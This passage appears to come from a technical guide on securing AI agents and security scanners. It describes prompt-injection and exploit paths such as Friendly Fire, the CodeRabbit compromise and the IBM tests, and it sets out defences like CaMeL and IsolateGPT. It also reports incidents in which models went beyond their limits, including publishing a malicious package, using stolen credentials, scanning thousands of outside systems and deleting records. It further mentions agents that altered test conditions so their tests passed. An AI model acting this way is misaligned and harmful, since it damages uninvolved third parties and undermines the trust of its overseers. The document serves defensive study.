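Meta allows an agent to change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it could browse the internet, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens an internal system. The switch has to be permanent because the text the agent read online is still in the prompt. If the agent regained its connection later, malicious instructions in that text could make it send out internal data.

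Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that if an agent reads untrusted text and can change things, it may do damage even without access to private data. For instance, an outsider in the three-tool example could get the agent to post something offensive. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

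The rule also applies to only one session at a time. An agent might read a hostile web page in one session and save a note about it, then read that note in a later session with access to private data and email. Each session seems to have only two properties unless the developer counts the note as untrustworthy input. When the rule relies on a person's approval, it has the same weaknesses as other approval prompts, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta also says that the rule supplements least privilege and isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes.

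### Two penetration tests

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (May 2026) give two detailed examples of exploitable paths in unnamed commercial products. Their team at IBM Research carried out the penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system, in 2025.

The first product was an assistant that diagnosed bugs on GitHub. When a developer put a special tag on an issue (a public bug report), the assistant copied the repository, read the issue and its comments, and suggested a fix. It could browse files and run a limited set of terminal commands.

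The testers found that somebody who could only read the code and open issues could influence the suggested fix. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the issue. An attacker could also use an issue to make the assistant run commands of their choice. The testers used this to reach the container where the assistant ran, connected it to their own server, and found that the container had access to cloud storage with copies of other customers' repositories.

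In the drawing, this path runs from a public issue through the model and the terminal to the container, and from there to other people's code. Several safeguards along it failed:

- The development team treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant did. But the developer saw a formatted page, while the assistant read the raw text, which could contain instructions that the page didn't show.
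- The terminal accepted only commands on an allowlist, but some of those commands could start other programs.
- The company's existing monitoring didn't flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.
- Nothing stopped the container from connecting to an outside server or reading repositories that had no connection with the issue.

The last gap extended the path the most. If the container had held only the repository under discussion and had no outside connection, an attacker who controlled the terminal could have damaged that copy and the suggested fix but reached little else.

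The second product let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools, including a Python interpreter, and write new tools. Here the possible attacker was a customer. The testers used both the interpreter and the custom tools to run system commands on the company's servers. With the interpreter, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The custom tools had a debugging page that ran code without involving the model, so the model could not have prevented the attack by refusing.

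The company had kept restrictions light because it expected customers to add safeguards before using their chatbots for real work. But the code ran on the company's own infrastructure, in a container with unrestricted outgoing connections and access to sensitive resources on the host. The container held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some stored data also carried over from one container to the next, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

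The tests show that a company's ordinary review process can miss a complete exploitable path, but two products are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. The testers also had access to the first product's source code, though they believe an outsider could have worked out the same things more slowly. Eykholt and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call based on its context, such as who made the request, who owns the repository and how sensitive the data is.

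Detailed rules can also lead to mistakes. The team also studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its permissions applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority, and the team warned that users could easily get them wrong. Hardy had run into the same problem with the fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

### How common are dangerous combinations?

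Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to count these combinations in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. A program searched each skill for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, contacting the network or starting other programs, and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations. For example, one forbidden combination was reading files and sending data out, because together they allow data theft.

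The program flagged 869 skills when it checked each one individually. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs. Each pair is counted once because the method ignores the direction in which data flows between the two skills. The program flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%) because together the two skills had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

Most of these were false alarms. The program matched words as well as code, so a skill whose description said it needed no keys could appear to use them. A person checked 200 of the flagged combinations with help from two language models. After weighting the sample to match the full set, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flagged combinations were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. This would be about 4% of all pairs if the combinations flagged for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

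Even that estimate is uncertain, because only one person checked the results, and that person saw the models' answers before deciding. The study also assumes that all of a user's skills run together with no isolation between them. Still, a user with 20 skills has 190 pairs, so a 4% rate would mean seven or eight risky ones. The 57% of skills that the program flagged individually may matter more in practice, though they too must include many false alarms.

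Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a dangerous combination. They gave three Claude models pairs of skills and directly asked them to download a file and run it, which was forbidden. Each model had nine trials. Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

A control experiment on six models from other developers suggests that the skills had little to do with the earlier result. The models agreed to the same request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. These models had no working tools, so the experiment could measure only whether they agreed. The Claude models had a terminal, which they could use to download and run a file without any skill. The experiments are therefore better evidence of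 the models' willingness to comply than of the danger of the skill pairs.

A combination of tools can also leak sensitive information when there is no attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents TOP-Bench, a set of tests in which an agent gets an ordinary request and six standard tools. The agent can infer the sensitive fact only by combining the outputs of several tools. For instance, a calendar might show regular appointments at an address that a map identifies as a cancer clinic. The benchmark scores an agent both on finishing the task and on not disclosing what it inferred, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on privacy alone. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two wouldn't flag this case, because it involves no hostile text.

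### Tracking where data came from

In the three-tool example, the operator had to stop the agent from using private files in any reply. A harness can't easily be more selective, because once the model has read a file, no record shows which words of its reply came from the file. Information-flow tracking keeps such a record by labeling each piece of data with its source.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines these labels with two separate models. In April 2025, Willison welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. In the three-tool example, it would work roughly like this:

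1. A planning model sees the operator's request but none of the messages or files. It writes a short program that fetches a message, finds the question, looks up the answer and posts a reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result in a variable. The planning model doesn't read the contents.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a message, the interpreter gives it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
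4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources. If the program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the operator's policy. It could post a reply based on public files and refuse one that contains text from a private file.

An instruction hidden in a message can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the message. But the instruction can still lead the quarantined model to return a wrong value, which the program will then use in a permitted step.

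*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how much each part of CaMeL helps against attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on. Without a defence, 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and adding labels and policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%. None succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode.

Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which a value affects what the program does without being copied. Suppose the program posts "yes" if a private file mentions a merger and "no" if it doesn't. The post contains no text from the file but still reveals whether the file mentions a merger. Strict mode gives the post the file's label, so the policy can block it. The policy may also block harmless posts that depend only slightly on private data.

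The result of zero depends on having a precise policy for every tool, and the same paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a test. Another limit is that the planning model has to write the program before it knows what the messages contain. This suits predictable tasks better than tasks like a repository review, where each file may change what the agent should look at next.

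### Separate models and permission for one action

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates the tools instead of labelling the data. Each app runs in a "spoke" with its own model, memory and process. Spokes can't contact one another directly. They send requests in a fixed format to a central hub, where ordinary software passes them on if the user agrees. The hub also makes its own plan from the user's request before any app runs, and warns the user if an app requests something outside that plan.

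If an email app reads a hostile message with instructions to fetch documents from the user's cloud drive, its model may follow them. But the app has no access to the drive, so it has to send a request through the hub, and the user sees an unexpected request.

Wu and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With it, 7.6% got as far as asking the user for permission, always with a warning. The success rate with isolation would depend on how many users ignored the warning, which the experiment didn't test. Attacks within a single app were out of scope, so the hostile message could still misuse the email app itself, although IsolateGPT asks the user before an app does anything irreversible.

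Other designs grant permission for a particular action or stage. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. SEAgent, also in Rashidi's review, treats agents that pass requests to one another as possible confused deputies and records the flows between them and their tools. *ToolFence* (2026) lists in advance the calls a task should need, including their specific inputs. Calls that match go ahead at once, and a separate model reviews the rest.

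Single-use permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do later, but they have to cover the data as well as the tool. An agent allowed to post one reply can still post a private document if nobody has checked where the text came from.

### What these defences cost

All of these designs add work, mostly by calling models more often or giving them longer prompts. This costs more because model companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *ToolFence* both measured CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for agents that use tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and compared it with Fides, another information-flow system. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow tracking to agents that use a web browser.

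| Defence | Test | Cost with the defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, median task | 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens | *Indirect Prompt Injections* |
| CaMeL | 200 AgentDojo cases | 81.7 seconds per case, up from 6.3 | *ToolFence* |
| ToolFence | The same 200 cases | 10.3 seconds per case, up from 6.3 | *ToolFence* |
| CaMeL | 17 computer-use tasks | $5.40 in total; 1.6 times the input tokens and 35 times the output tokens | *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* |
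| Fides | The same 17 tasks | $76.07 in total; 29 times the input tokens and 143 times the output tokens | *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* |
| SPIDES | Browser tasks with several models | $0.37 to $1.42 per run, up from $0.17 to $0.66 | *SPIDES* |
| IsolateGPT | Requests in which several apps work together | 49.3 seconds, up from 24.7 | Wu and colleagues |

IsolateGPT added a delay of under 30% for about three-quarters of the requests tested, since many of them involved one app or none. The researchers also calculated the price for a tenth of the requests, and it was 1.85 times as high.

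CaMeL's output grows so much in computer use because the planning model can't see the screen and has to write a long program that covers every situation the agent might meet. The agents with defences also had up to five attempts at each of the 17 tasks, which may explain part of the increase.

Low average token use can also mislead when it covers only successful runs. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a version of CaMeL used on average about a fifth as many tokens in its successful runs as an agent without a defence, but it succeeded on just a few of the tasks.

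A company that builds its own agent may accept even a tripled token bill if the agent handles customer records. A 13-fold delay would be harder to accept in a tool that people use interactively. People who connect ready-made tools to another company's agent usually can't add CaMeL or IsolateGPT, because both change how the harness works. Willison therefore advises these users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication.

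## Why does connecting a scanner to an execution pipeline change the threat model?

A scanner examines material that strangers wrote, so it always meets one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The other two, access to private data and a way to send it out, depend on what the scanner's owner connects it to. A scanner that runs on an empty machine and only produces a report can expose little data and has few ways to send it out. In an execution pipeline, the same scanner may run on a machine that has a network connection and holds the keys the company uses to publish its software.

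An attacker still gets in through the material being scanned. But an attacker who takes control of the scanner can now reach everything the pipeline can, so a threat model that covers only the scanner leaves out most of the possible damage. The model must also cover the scanner's permissions and every later step that relies on its findings.

### Three ways to connect a scanner

The agent reviewing the unfamiliar repository could read the files and write a report for the developer. It could also install the project and run its tests. Or its report could go to a pipeline that acts on it, for example by adding the project to the company's product if the agent found no problems.

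| Arrangement | Outsider's point of entry | What is exposed | Worst result | Cost of a wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner only reads and reports | A file that triggers a flaw in the scanner, or text that misleads a model | The scanner's process and whatever that process can reach | The outsider's code runs with the scanner's rights | A person wastes time on a false alarm or trusts bad code |
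| The scanner runs what it examines | Any code that it installs, builds or tests | Every file, credential and connection within reach of that code | The outsider steals credentials and uses them on other systems | The same, but the code may do its damage before there is any finding |
| Findings start other automated steps | The finding itself, plus the entry points of the scanner that produced it | Everything that the later steps can change | The pipeline publishes hostile code or shuts down something harmless | The pipeline acts on the mistake at once and may repeat it many times |

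A pipeline can also act on the findings of a scanner that never runs anything. An outsider then only has to influence the findings, and may not need to run code on the scanner's machine.

### Flaws in a scanner that only reads

Before a scanner can look for anything suspicious, it has to unpack archives, decode text and work out the structure of each file, using code called a parser. If the parser mishandles an unusual file, the file's author may be able to run code on the scanner's machine, even though the scanner wasn't designed to run anything.

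Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a related flaw in Codex. The product mishandled text that it passed to Git, so opening a malicious folder could let an attacker's code run with the user's rights. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Codex can do much more than read, so this isn't a pure example of the first arrangement. But a developer who only wanted to look at the unfamiliar repository would also have started by opening its folder. Tools that seem only to read files often start other programs, and each of those programs also handles the untrusted text.

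If the scanner uses a language model, the text it scans can also mislead the model. An agent that can only read and report has no tool for stealing a file, so an injected instruction can affect only the report. For example, it might cause the agent to leave out a serious flaw. This does little harm if the developer treats the report as one opinion among several, but a developer who relies on it may install hostile code.

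To run code on a scanner that only reads its input, an outsider has to find a flaw, which the scanner's maker can fix. If the scanner also runs what it examines, the outsider doesn't need a flaw, because running that code is part of the scanner's normal work.

### Why scanners run what they examine

Static analysis examines code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the code and monitors what it does, which can reveal behaviour that is hard to find by reading. For example, a program might contain nothing harmful but download something harmful after it starts. Static analysis may show only an ordinary download, while dynamic analysis can show what happens next.

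A scanner's owner may also run a stranger's code without intending to do dynamic analysis. Some checks require the project's packages to be installed, and many packages run their own code during installation. An owner who thinks the scanner only reads code may leave credentials on the machine that they would not have given to a program they meant to run.

A correct finding can also provide less protection when the scanner runs the code. A scanner that only reads a program can usually warn people before anyone runs it, but one that runs the program may issue its warning after the program has sent the scanner's credentials to an attacker. Better detection would still help the scanner's customers, but it wouldn't undo the leak.

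### When a finding starts the next step

A pipeline can act automatically on either a warning or a clean result. After a warning, it might delete a package, block an account or have another agent write a fix. After a clean result, it might add the code to the company's product or publish a new version. An outsider who wants the company to accept hostile code needs a clean result. One who wants to disrupt the company might try to cause a false alarm about something it depends on.

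A scanner can also produce many false alarms with no attacker involved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it checks 100,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That gives 99 correct warnings and about 500 false ones, so only about one warning in six is right. In general, if m is the share of packages that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless packages that it wrongly flags, the share of warnings that are correct is:

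md / (md + (1 − m)f)

A person checking the warnings would waste time on 500 harmless packages but keep them, whereas a pipeline that deleted everything the scanner flagged would remove all 500. The scanner also missed one malicious package, which would get through unreviewed if the pipeline automatically accepted everything that wasn't flagged.

Automatic action can be fast enough to justify these drawbacks. Removing a malicious package within minutes may prevent many infections, and the operator can later restore a harmless package removed by mistake. Automatic publication is harder to justify, because customers may install the new version before anyone withdraws it.

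The confused deputy problem returns here. The pipeline uses the company's authority when it acts on a finding, but that finding may depend partly on text from a stranger with no authority over the company's software. If the pipeline treats "no problems found" as permission to publish, anyone who can influence that result can influence what the company publishes.

### Two directions of harm

When a scanner is connected to an execution pipeline, the code it examines can harm the machine it runs on, and the scanner can harm systems outside its scope. For example, a repository's tests might steal the developer's credentials, or a reviewing agent might find a web address in the code and attack the server behind it.

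The owner of a scanner's host bears at least some of the loss if the host is compromised, and has a strong reason to prevent it. If the scanner attacks somebody else's system, the harm falls on a person who never agreed to the scan and may not know that the scanner exists.

Removing secrets from the sandbox limits what examined material can steal, but it doesn't stop the scanner from attacking others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes this point about the company's own test environments, where an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even if the environment holds only fictional systems and no sensitive information.

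Blocking network access stops stolen data from leaving and keeps the scanner away from other people's systems. But a scanner that tests live servers has to connect to them, so its owner needs to decide exactly which servers are in scope and block connections to all others.

Hostile material might take over a scanner and use its network connection and credentials to attack a third party. The scanner's owner would then be a victim too, but would look to the third party like the source of the attack.

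### The Friendly Fire experiment

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a US AI policy research organization, published Friendly Fire, an experiment on the first direction of harm. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested whether code under review could make a reviewing agent attack the machine it ran on. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

Claude Code ran in auto mode and Codex in auto-review mode, both on Linux. In these modes, a classifier can approve commands without asking a person. The researchers added no outside tools or special settings.

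Researchers gave each agent a modified copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, and asked it to perform security testing. Files in that copy led the agent to run an included program without anyone's approval. This gave the researchers remote code execution through the agent that was supposed to find such threats.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified that the added files didn't belong to the genuine library, but the agent ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

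The AI Now Institute blames the agents' inability to separate untrusted data from safe instructions. The wording of the request may also have contributed, because "security testing" can reasonably include running a program. A request to read the source code would have made it clearer that the agent shouldn't run anything. But a user who asks for a security test hasn't agreed to give an unknown program access to the whole machine.

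AI Now published no success rate, saying only that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". Even a low rate could be enough for someone attacking many users. If the attack worked in one review out of ten, and 50 companies each reviewed the same library once, it would have about a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the reviews were independent. The difference between a 10% and a 90% risk would matter much more to a single company.

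Milanov and Khlaaf also ended the experiment once the program had run. They didn't try to escape a sandbox, gain more privileges on the machine or reach other systems. They argue that a sandbox might not have contained such an attack and point to earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. That is a reasonable concern, but they didn't test it.

According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the program ran directly on the host with no sandbox, and nobody had reported a real attack using the method. Codex's default sandbox would limit what the same program could do, unless auto-review allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

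The Hacker News also pointed out that both self-approving modes were opt-in, which limited how many people were exposed. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so that limit no longer applies there. The July result doesn't show whether the attack would still work against the strengthened classifier.

The AI Now Institute told both companies about its findings, even though the attack fell outside their policies for reporting security flaws. According to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, neither company had answered a request for comment by publication.

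The risk increases if a pipeline starts the review. Some companies update their software packages automatically and might use an agent to check each update for malware. The AI Now Institute warns that this check could trigger the attack, with no developer present to notice anything odd. It also warns against feeding an agent's output into an automated pipeline that doesn't clean its input.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, disputes that the findings undermine the use of AI for defence. Mahammadli blames setups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process. The experiment fits that explanation well, because the same agent read the stranger's files, chose the command and had the user's rights on the machine.

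### A code-review service with access to a million repositories

An outsider can use a scanner to attack its owner without deceiving a language model. The best-documented compromise of CodeRabbit, an AI code-review service, went through a conventional static analyzer.

CodeRabbit reviews pull requests in repositories that developers connect to it. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, developers chose which repositories the service could scan and gave it write access to them. It then ran static analyzers for several programming languages on the submitted code. BeyondMachines reports that the Ruby analyzer, RuboCop, processed configuration files submitted with the code. A user who submitted a pull request could therefore influence how RuboCop ran on CodeRabbit's production servers.

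*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) reports that researchers at Kudelski Security used this weakness to run their own code on those servers. They obtained API tokens and other secrets belonging to CodeRabbit and gained read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones. They could also have accessed CodeRabbit's database.

A stranger could therefore use one pull request, processed by an ordinary analyzer, to reach the code of many unrelated customers. The analyzer accepted settings from an untrusted source and ran where it could reach the service's secrets, which gave access to far more than the repository under review. As with the bug-diagnosis assistant that IBM's team tested, restricting access to one repository would have limited the damage.

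A static analyzer is supposed to read code without running it, so the service might have looked like the first arrangement in the table. The configuration file turned it into the second. Anyone assessing the service would have had to ask what the analyzer could be made to do, as well as what its designers intended.

While the researchers' code was running on the production servers, CodeRabbit's review feature posted a comment on the pull request warning of a critical security risk. The warning was correct, but it didn't stop the code because the component that wrote the comment had no control over the one that ran the analyzer.

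CodeRabbit confirmed the vulnerability and says the researchers' report let it fix the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously. The case still shows how much a code-review service can add to its customers' threat models. A pull request to one repository could have exposed all of CodeRabbit's customers, even those that were careful about who could submit code to their own repositories.

CodeRabbit wasn't the only code-review service with this kind of problem. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes remote code execution on another company's production server and the leak of an Amazon cloud key with administrator rights.

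### How Anthropic found its three incidents

Friendly Fire and the CodeRabbit case were deliberate tests by security researchers. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, were accidents that reached organizations that had no part in the tests. The earliest dated from April.

After OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the capture-the-flag exercises. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

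Six runs out of 141,006 (about one in 23,500) isn't a reliable estimate of how often models do this, because the runs covered many different tasks and four of the six involved the same one. The review also missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

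### A malware scanner that leaked its credentials

In the incident most relevant to scanners, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It found setup instructions for the company's new developers that included installing a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company would install it.

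The registry was real, and the model spent most of its session trying to register the accounts it needed. At one point it tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized by then that this was no longer just an exercise. It also says the model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

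After Mythos 5 published the package, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes all 15 were scanners belonging to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One of these scanners leaked its credentials to a collection point the model had set up. Mythos 5 then used those credentials to access the vendor's live database.

The vendor's systems were connected in a way that let a package from an unknown author lead to its data:

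- The scanner took new packages from a registry where strangers can publish.
- It installed the package automatically, which ran the package's code.
- That code could reach credentials that worked outside the scanner.
- The scanner's network connection let the code send those credentials to a stranger.
- The vendor's database then accepted the credentials from somebody who shouldn't have had them.

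A malware scanner may have to run hostile code to find out what it does, so installing the package wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the scanner's owner should expect some packages to attack it. The danger came from running the package where it could reach useful credentials and had a connection it could use to send them out. The same combination leaked an employee's cloud credentials in Anthropic's February exercise.

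Anthropic first suggested that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. In September, it instead described scanners that deliberately install packages in sandboxes to look for problems. The later explanation makes more sense for a company that checks packages for malware. It also suggests that the vendor had some isolation but that it failed to protect the credentials. Perhaps the scanner needed them to log in to a database and store its results.

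Anthropic reports a credential leak from only one of the 15 systems, which is modest evidence that scanners can run a malicious package without exposing their keys. It doesn't show that the other 14 were secure against a determined attacker, because Mythos 5 wrote the package for the fictional company. Its plan didn't include attacking security scanners, and it had no information that the vendor existed.

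That lack of a plan matters for the threat model. Owners often ask who might want to attack them, but a scanner that installs every new package also encounters malware meant for other people, and may be among the first machines to run it. The vendor did nothing to attract Mythos 5 beyond running its normal service.

The events also moved too quickly for a person to approve each step. Anthropic says the package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) checked public records and found that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication on July 18, and that it was downloaded 19 times through Python's standard installer that day. The download count doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's figure of 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once and a download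 doesn't always lead to an installation.

PyPI's response is an example of the third arrangement, in which a finding leads directly to another step, if Anthropic is right that the removal was automatic. The removal limited the damage, but the 15 scanners had already run the package.

The incident involved both directions of harm. Material that the vendor was scanning acted on the scanner's host, and an Anthropic agent that could publish software harmed systems outside its scope. The two organizations had not connected their systems directly, but PyPI linked them.

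When the scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model interpreted them as scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but later assessed the models' behaviour as misaligned. The vendor's lack of limits would have mattered in either case, because its scanner could not distinguish a package from a criminal, a researcher or a confused model.

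### A model that scanned about 9,000 targets

The second direction of harm is clearer in an incident involving an internal research model. The model was supposed to attack a practice machine through a gateway. The exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours, and the model looked for another way to find the hidden data.

The model could reach the internet by passing its traffic through the practice targets, which had an open connection. Lampson's rule that a confined program may call only other confined programs would have prohibited this route. Restricting the model's own machine isn't enough if the model can use a neighbouring machine without the same restriction.

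According to Anthropic, the model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned network addresses near its original target and decided that the machines there belonged to other contestants, when they belonged to outsiders. The model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found and broke into one company's internet-facing application.

The model used basic, well-known methods. Anthropic mentions a page that exposed credentials and a common weakness in how websites query their databases. The model also downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. An automated scanner can check thousands of systems until it finds one with weak protection, so the model didn't need a rare skill or an unknown flaw. It caused harm even if most of the 9,000 targets were well defended.

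A scanner that could only report would have listed possible weaknesses. The scan might still have been unwelcome, since the owners hadn't agreed to it, but a person could have noticed that the addresses were outside the exercise. This model could act on what it found, so its mistake about who owned the machines led directly to a break-in.

The model stopped after it identified the cloud account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise. By Anthropic's timeline, it started breaking into neighbouring machines around its 772nd action and labelled the company out of scope at its 1,238th, more than 460 actions later. An enforced list of permitted addresses would have blocked the first attempt to break into a neighbouring machine.

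The remaining incident also came from a mistake about the target. The fictional company in an exercise for Claude Opus 4.7 had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. It extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found. Anthropic added in its September account that the model had deleted records.

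A human tester might make the same mistake about a name, but would normally have a written list of the systems the client had agreed to let them test. Claude had no such list, and the fictional company's name didn't establish which machines belonged to it.

Anthropic contacted the three affected organizations on July 27, nine days after the malicious package appeared on PyPI. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the activity before the company told them.

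## How can a pipeline that scans and runs untrusted code be made safer?

The simplest way to protect a scanner is never to run the code it examines. But a malware scanner that never ran code would miss anything a package does only after it starts. Scanners that look for security flaws have a different reason to run code, since a test can confirm a suspected flaw before anyone spends time on it.

### Tests that filter out false findings

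Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has tried both approaches. It first had older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, read high-risk code and report possible flaws. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), this showed some promise but produced too many false findings to use at scale. An engineer may need hours to disprove a plausible report that an agent can write in moments.

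Mozilla then built a harness in which the agent writes a test for each suspected flaw and runs it. With Claude Mythos Preview, this pipeline found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the filtering is extremely reliable when success has a clear definition. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, suit this method especially well because a tool called AddressSanitizer watches the program as it runs and either reports such an error or doesn't. Mozilla has seen fewer than 15 false positives alongside the 271 bugs, or under one report in 20. Most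 occurred because the agent changed a condition to make its test succeed, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing.

A good test can greatly reduce the number of reports an engineer has to check. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 100 are real. The tests reproduce 90 of the real flaws and wrongly confirm nine of the 900 false ones. The engineer then has 99 reports to check instead of 1,000, and about 91% of them are correct instead of 10%. But the tests fail to reproduce ten real flaws, which nobody will look at if the pipeline discards everything unconfirmed.

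### Flaws with no plain sign of success

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a test succeeded. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, published by Google's security firm Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) distinguishes flaws with a "binary" oracle, such as a crash, from flaws that need an "architectural" one, meaning knowledge of how the system is supposed to work.

Suppose the unfamiliar repository contains a program that lets any employee open any invoice. An agent can easily write a test that opens a colleague's invoice, and the test will succeed. Whether this is a flaw depends on who is supposed to see invoices, and the code may not contain that information. Czarniak notes that giving the agent a company's internal documents helps only partly, because these documents are often outdated or contradict one another.

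A failed test is hard to interpret too, because the flaw may not exist or the agent may have written the test badly. The agent can also report a false success if its test crashes an unrelated program.

If tests for this sort of flaw reproduced only 40 of the 100 real flaws in the invented example and wrongly confirmed 45 of the false ones, the pipeline would discard 60 real flaws, and fewer than half of the reports it kept would be correct. Czarniak therefore recommends keeping intensive agent audits mainly for important components with a clear oracle, such as C or C++ code, which is prone to memory errors. Login systems are an exception because a failure there would do enough damage to justify the extra checking.

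Even a flaw that the test reproduces may not matter much. The program might never reach the flawed code, or the flaw might be one that only an administrator can trigger, without gaining any new privileges. A person still has to judge whether the flaw matters.

### Four stages for the repository review

Mozilla gives each agent its own virtual machine and one file to examine. The machine has a copy of Firefox's source code but cannot publish changes. When the agent finishes, the harness saves its findings to an internal database and destroys the machine.

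Reviewing a stranger's repository calls for more separation, because hostile code that shares a machine with the agent could interfere with the review. By default, everything in a job on GitHub's automation service can reach the same secrets. *Under the hood* (2026) explains how GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on that service, instead divide a job into stages and specify what each stage may do, what it may produce, and which later stages may use the result. The developer could divide the repository review in the same way, into fetching, reading, running and reporting.

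The fetch stage downloads one exact version of the repository and the packages its tests need, without installing or running any of them. It saves everything in a read-only archive with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that later stages can confirm they have the same version. If the developer leaves a needed package off the download list, the tests will fail later and the developer can add it.

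In the read stage, an agent examines the archive with tools that open and search files but can't run commands. The harness stays outside the sandbox and contacts the model from there. The agent lists suspected flaws and, where it can, writes a small test for each one.

The run stage starts a new microVM for each test and uses no model. Ordinary software installs the packages, runs the test and stops it after a fixed time. Only a short record of the result leaves the microVM, which the host then deletes. The record can go back to the read stage for a limited number of further attempts, because the agent may need it to correct a faulty test. Hostile code could put misleading text in the record, but the agent has already read the attacker's files and can still only propose another test.

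The report stage is also ordinary software. It checks the findings and sends them to the developer, using the pipeline's only credential that can write to an outside system.

| Stage | Input | Network access | Credentials | Lifetime | Permitted output | Failure contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
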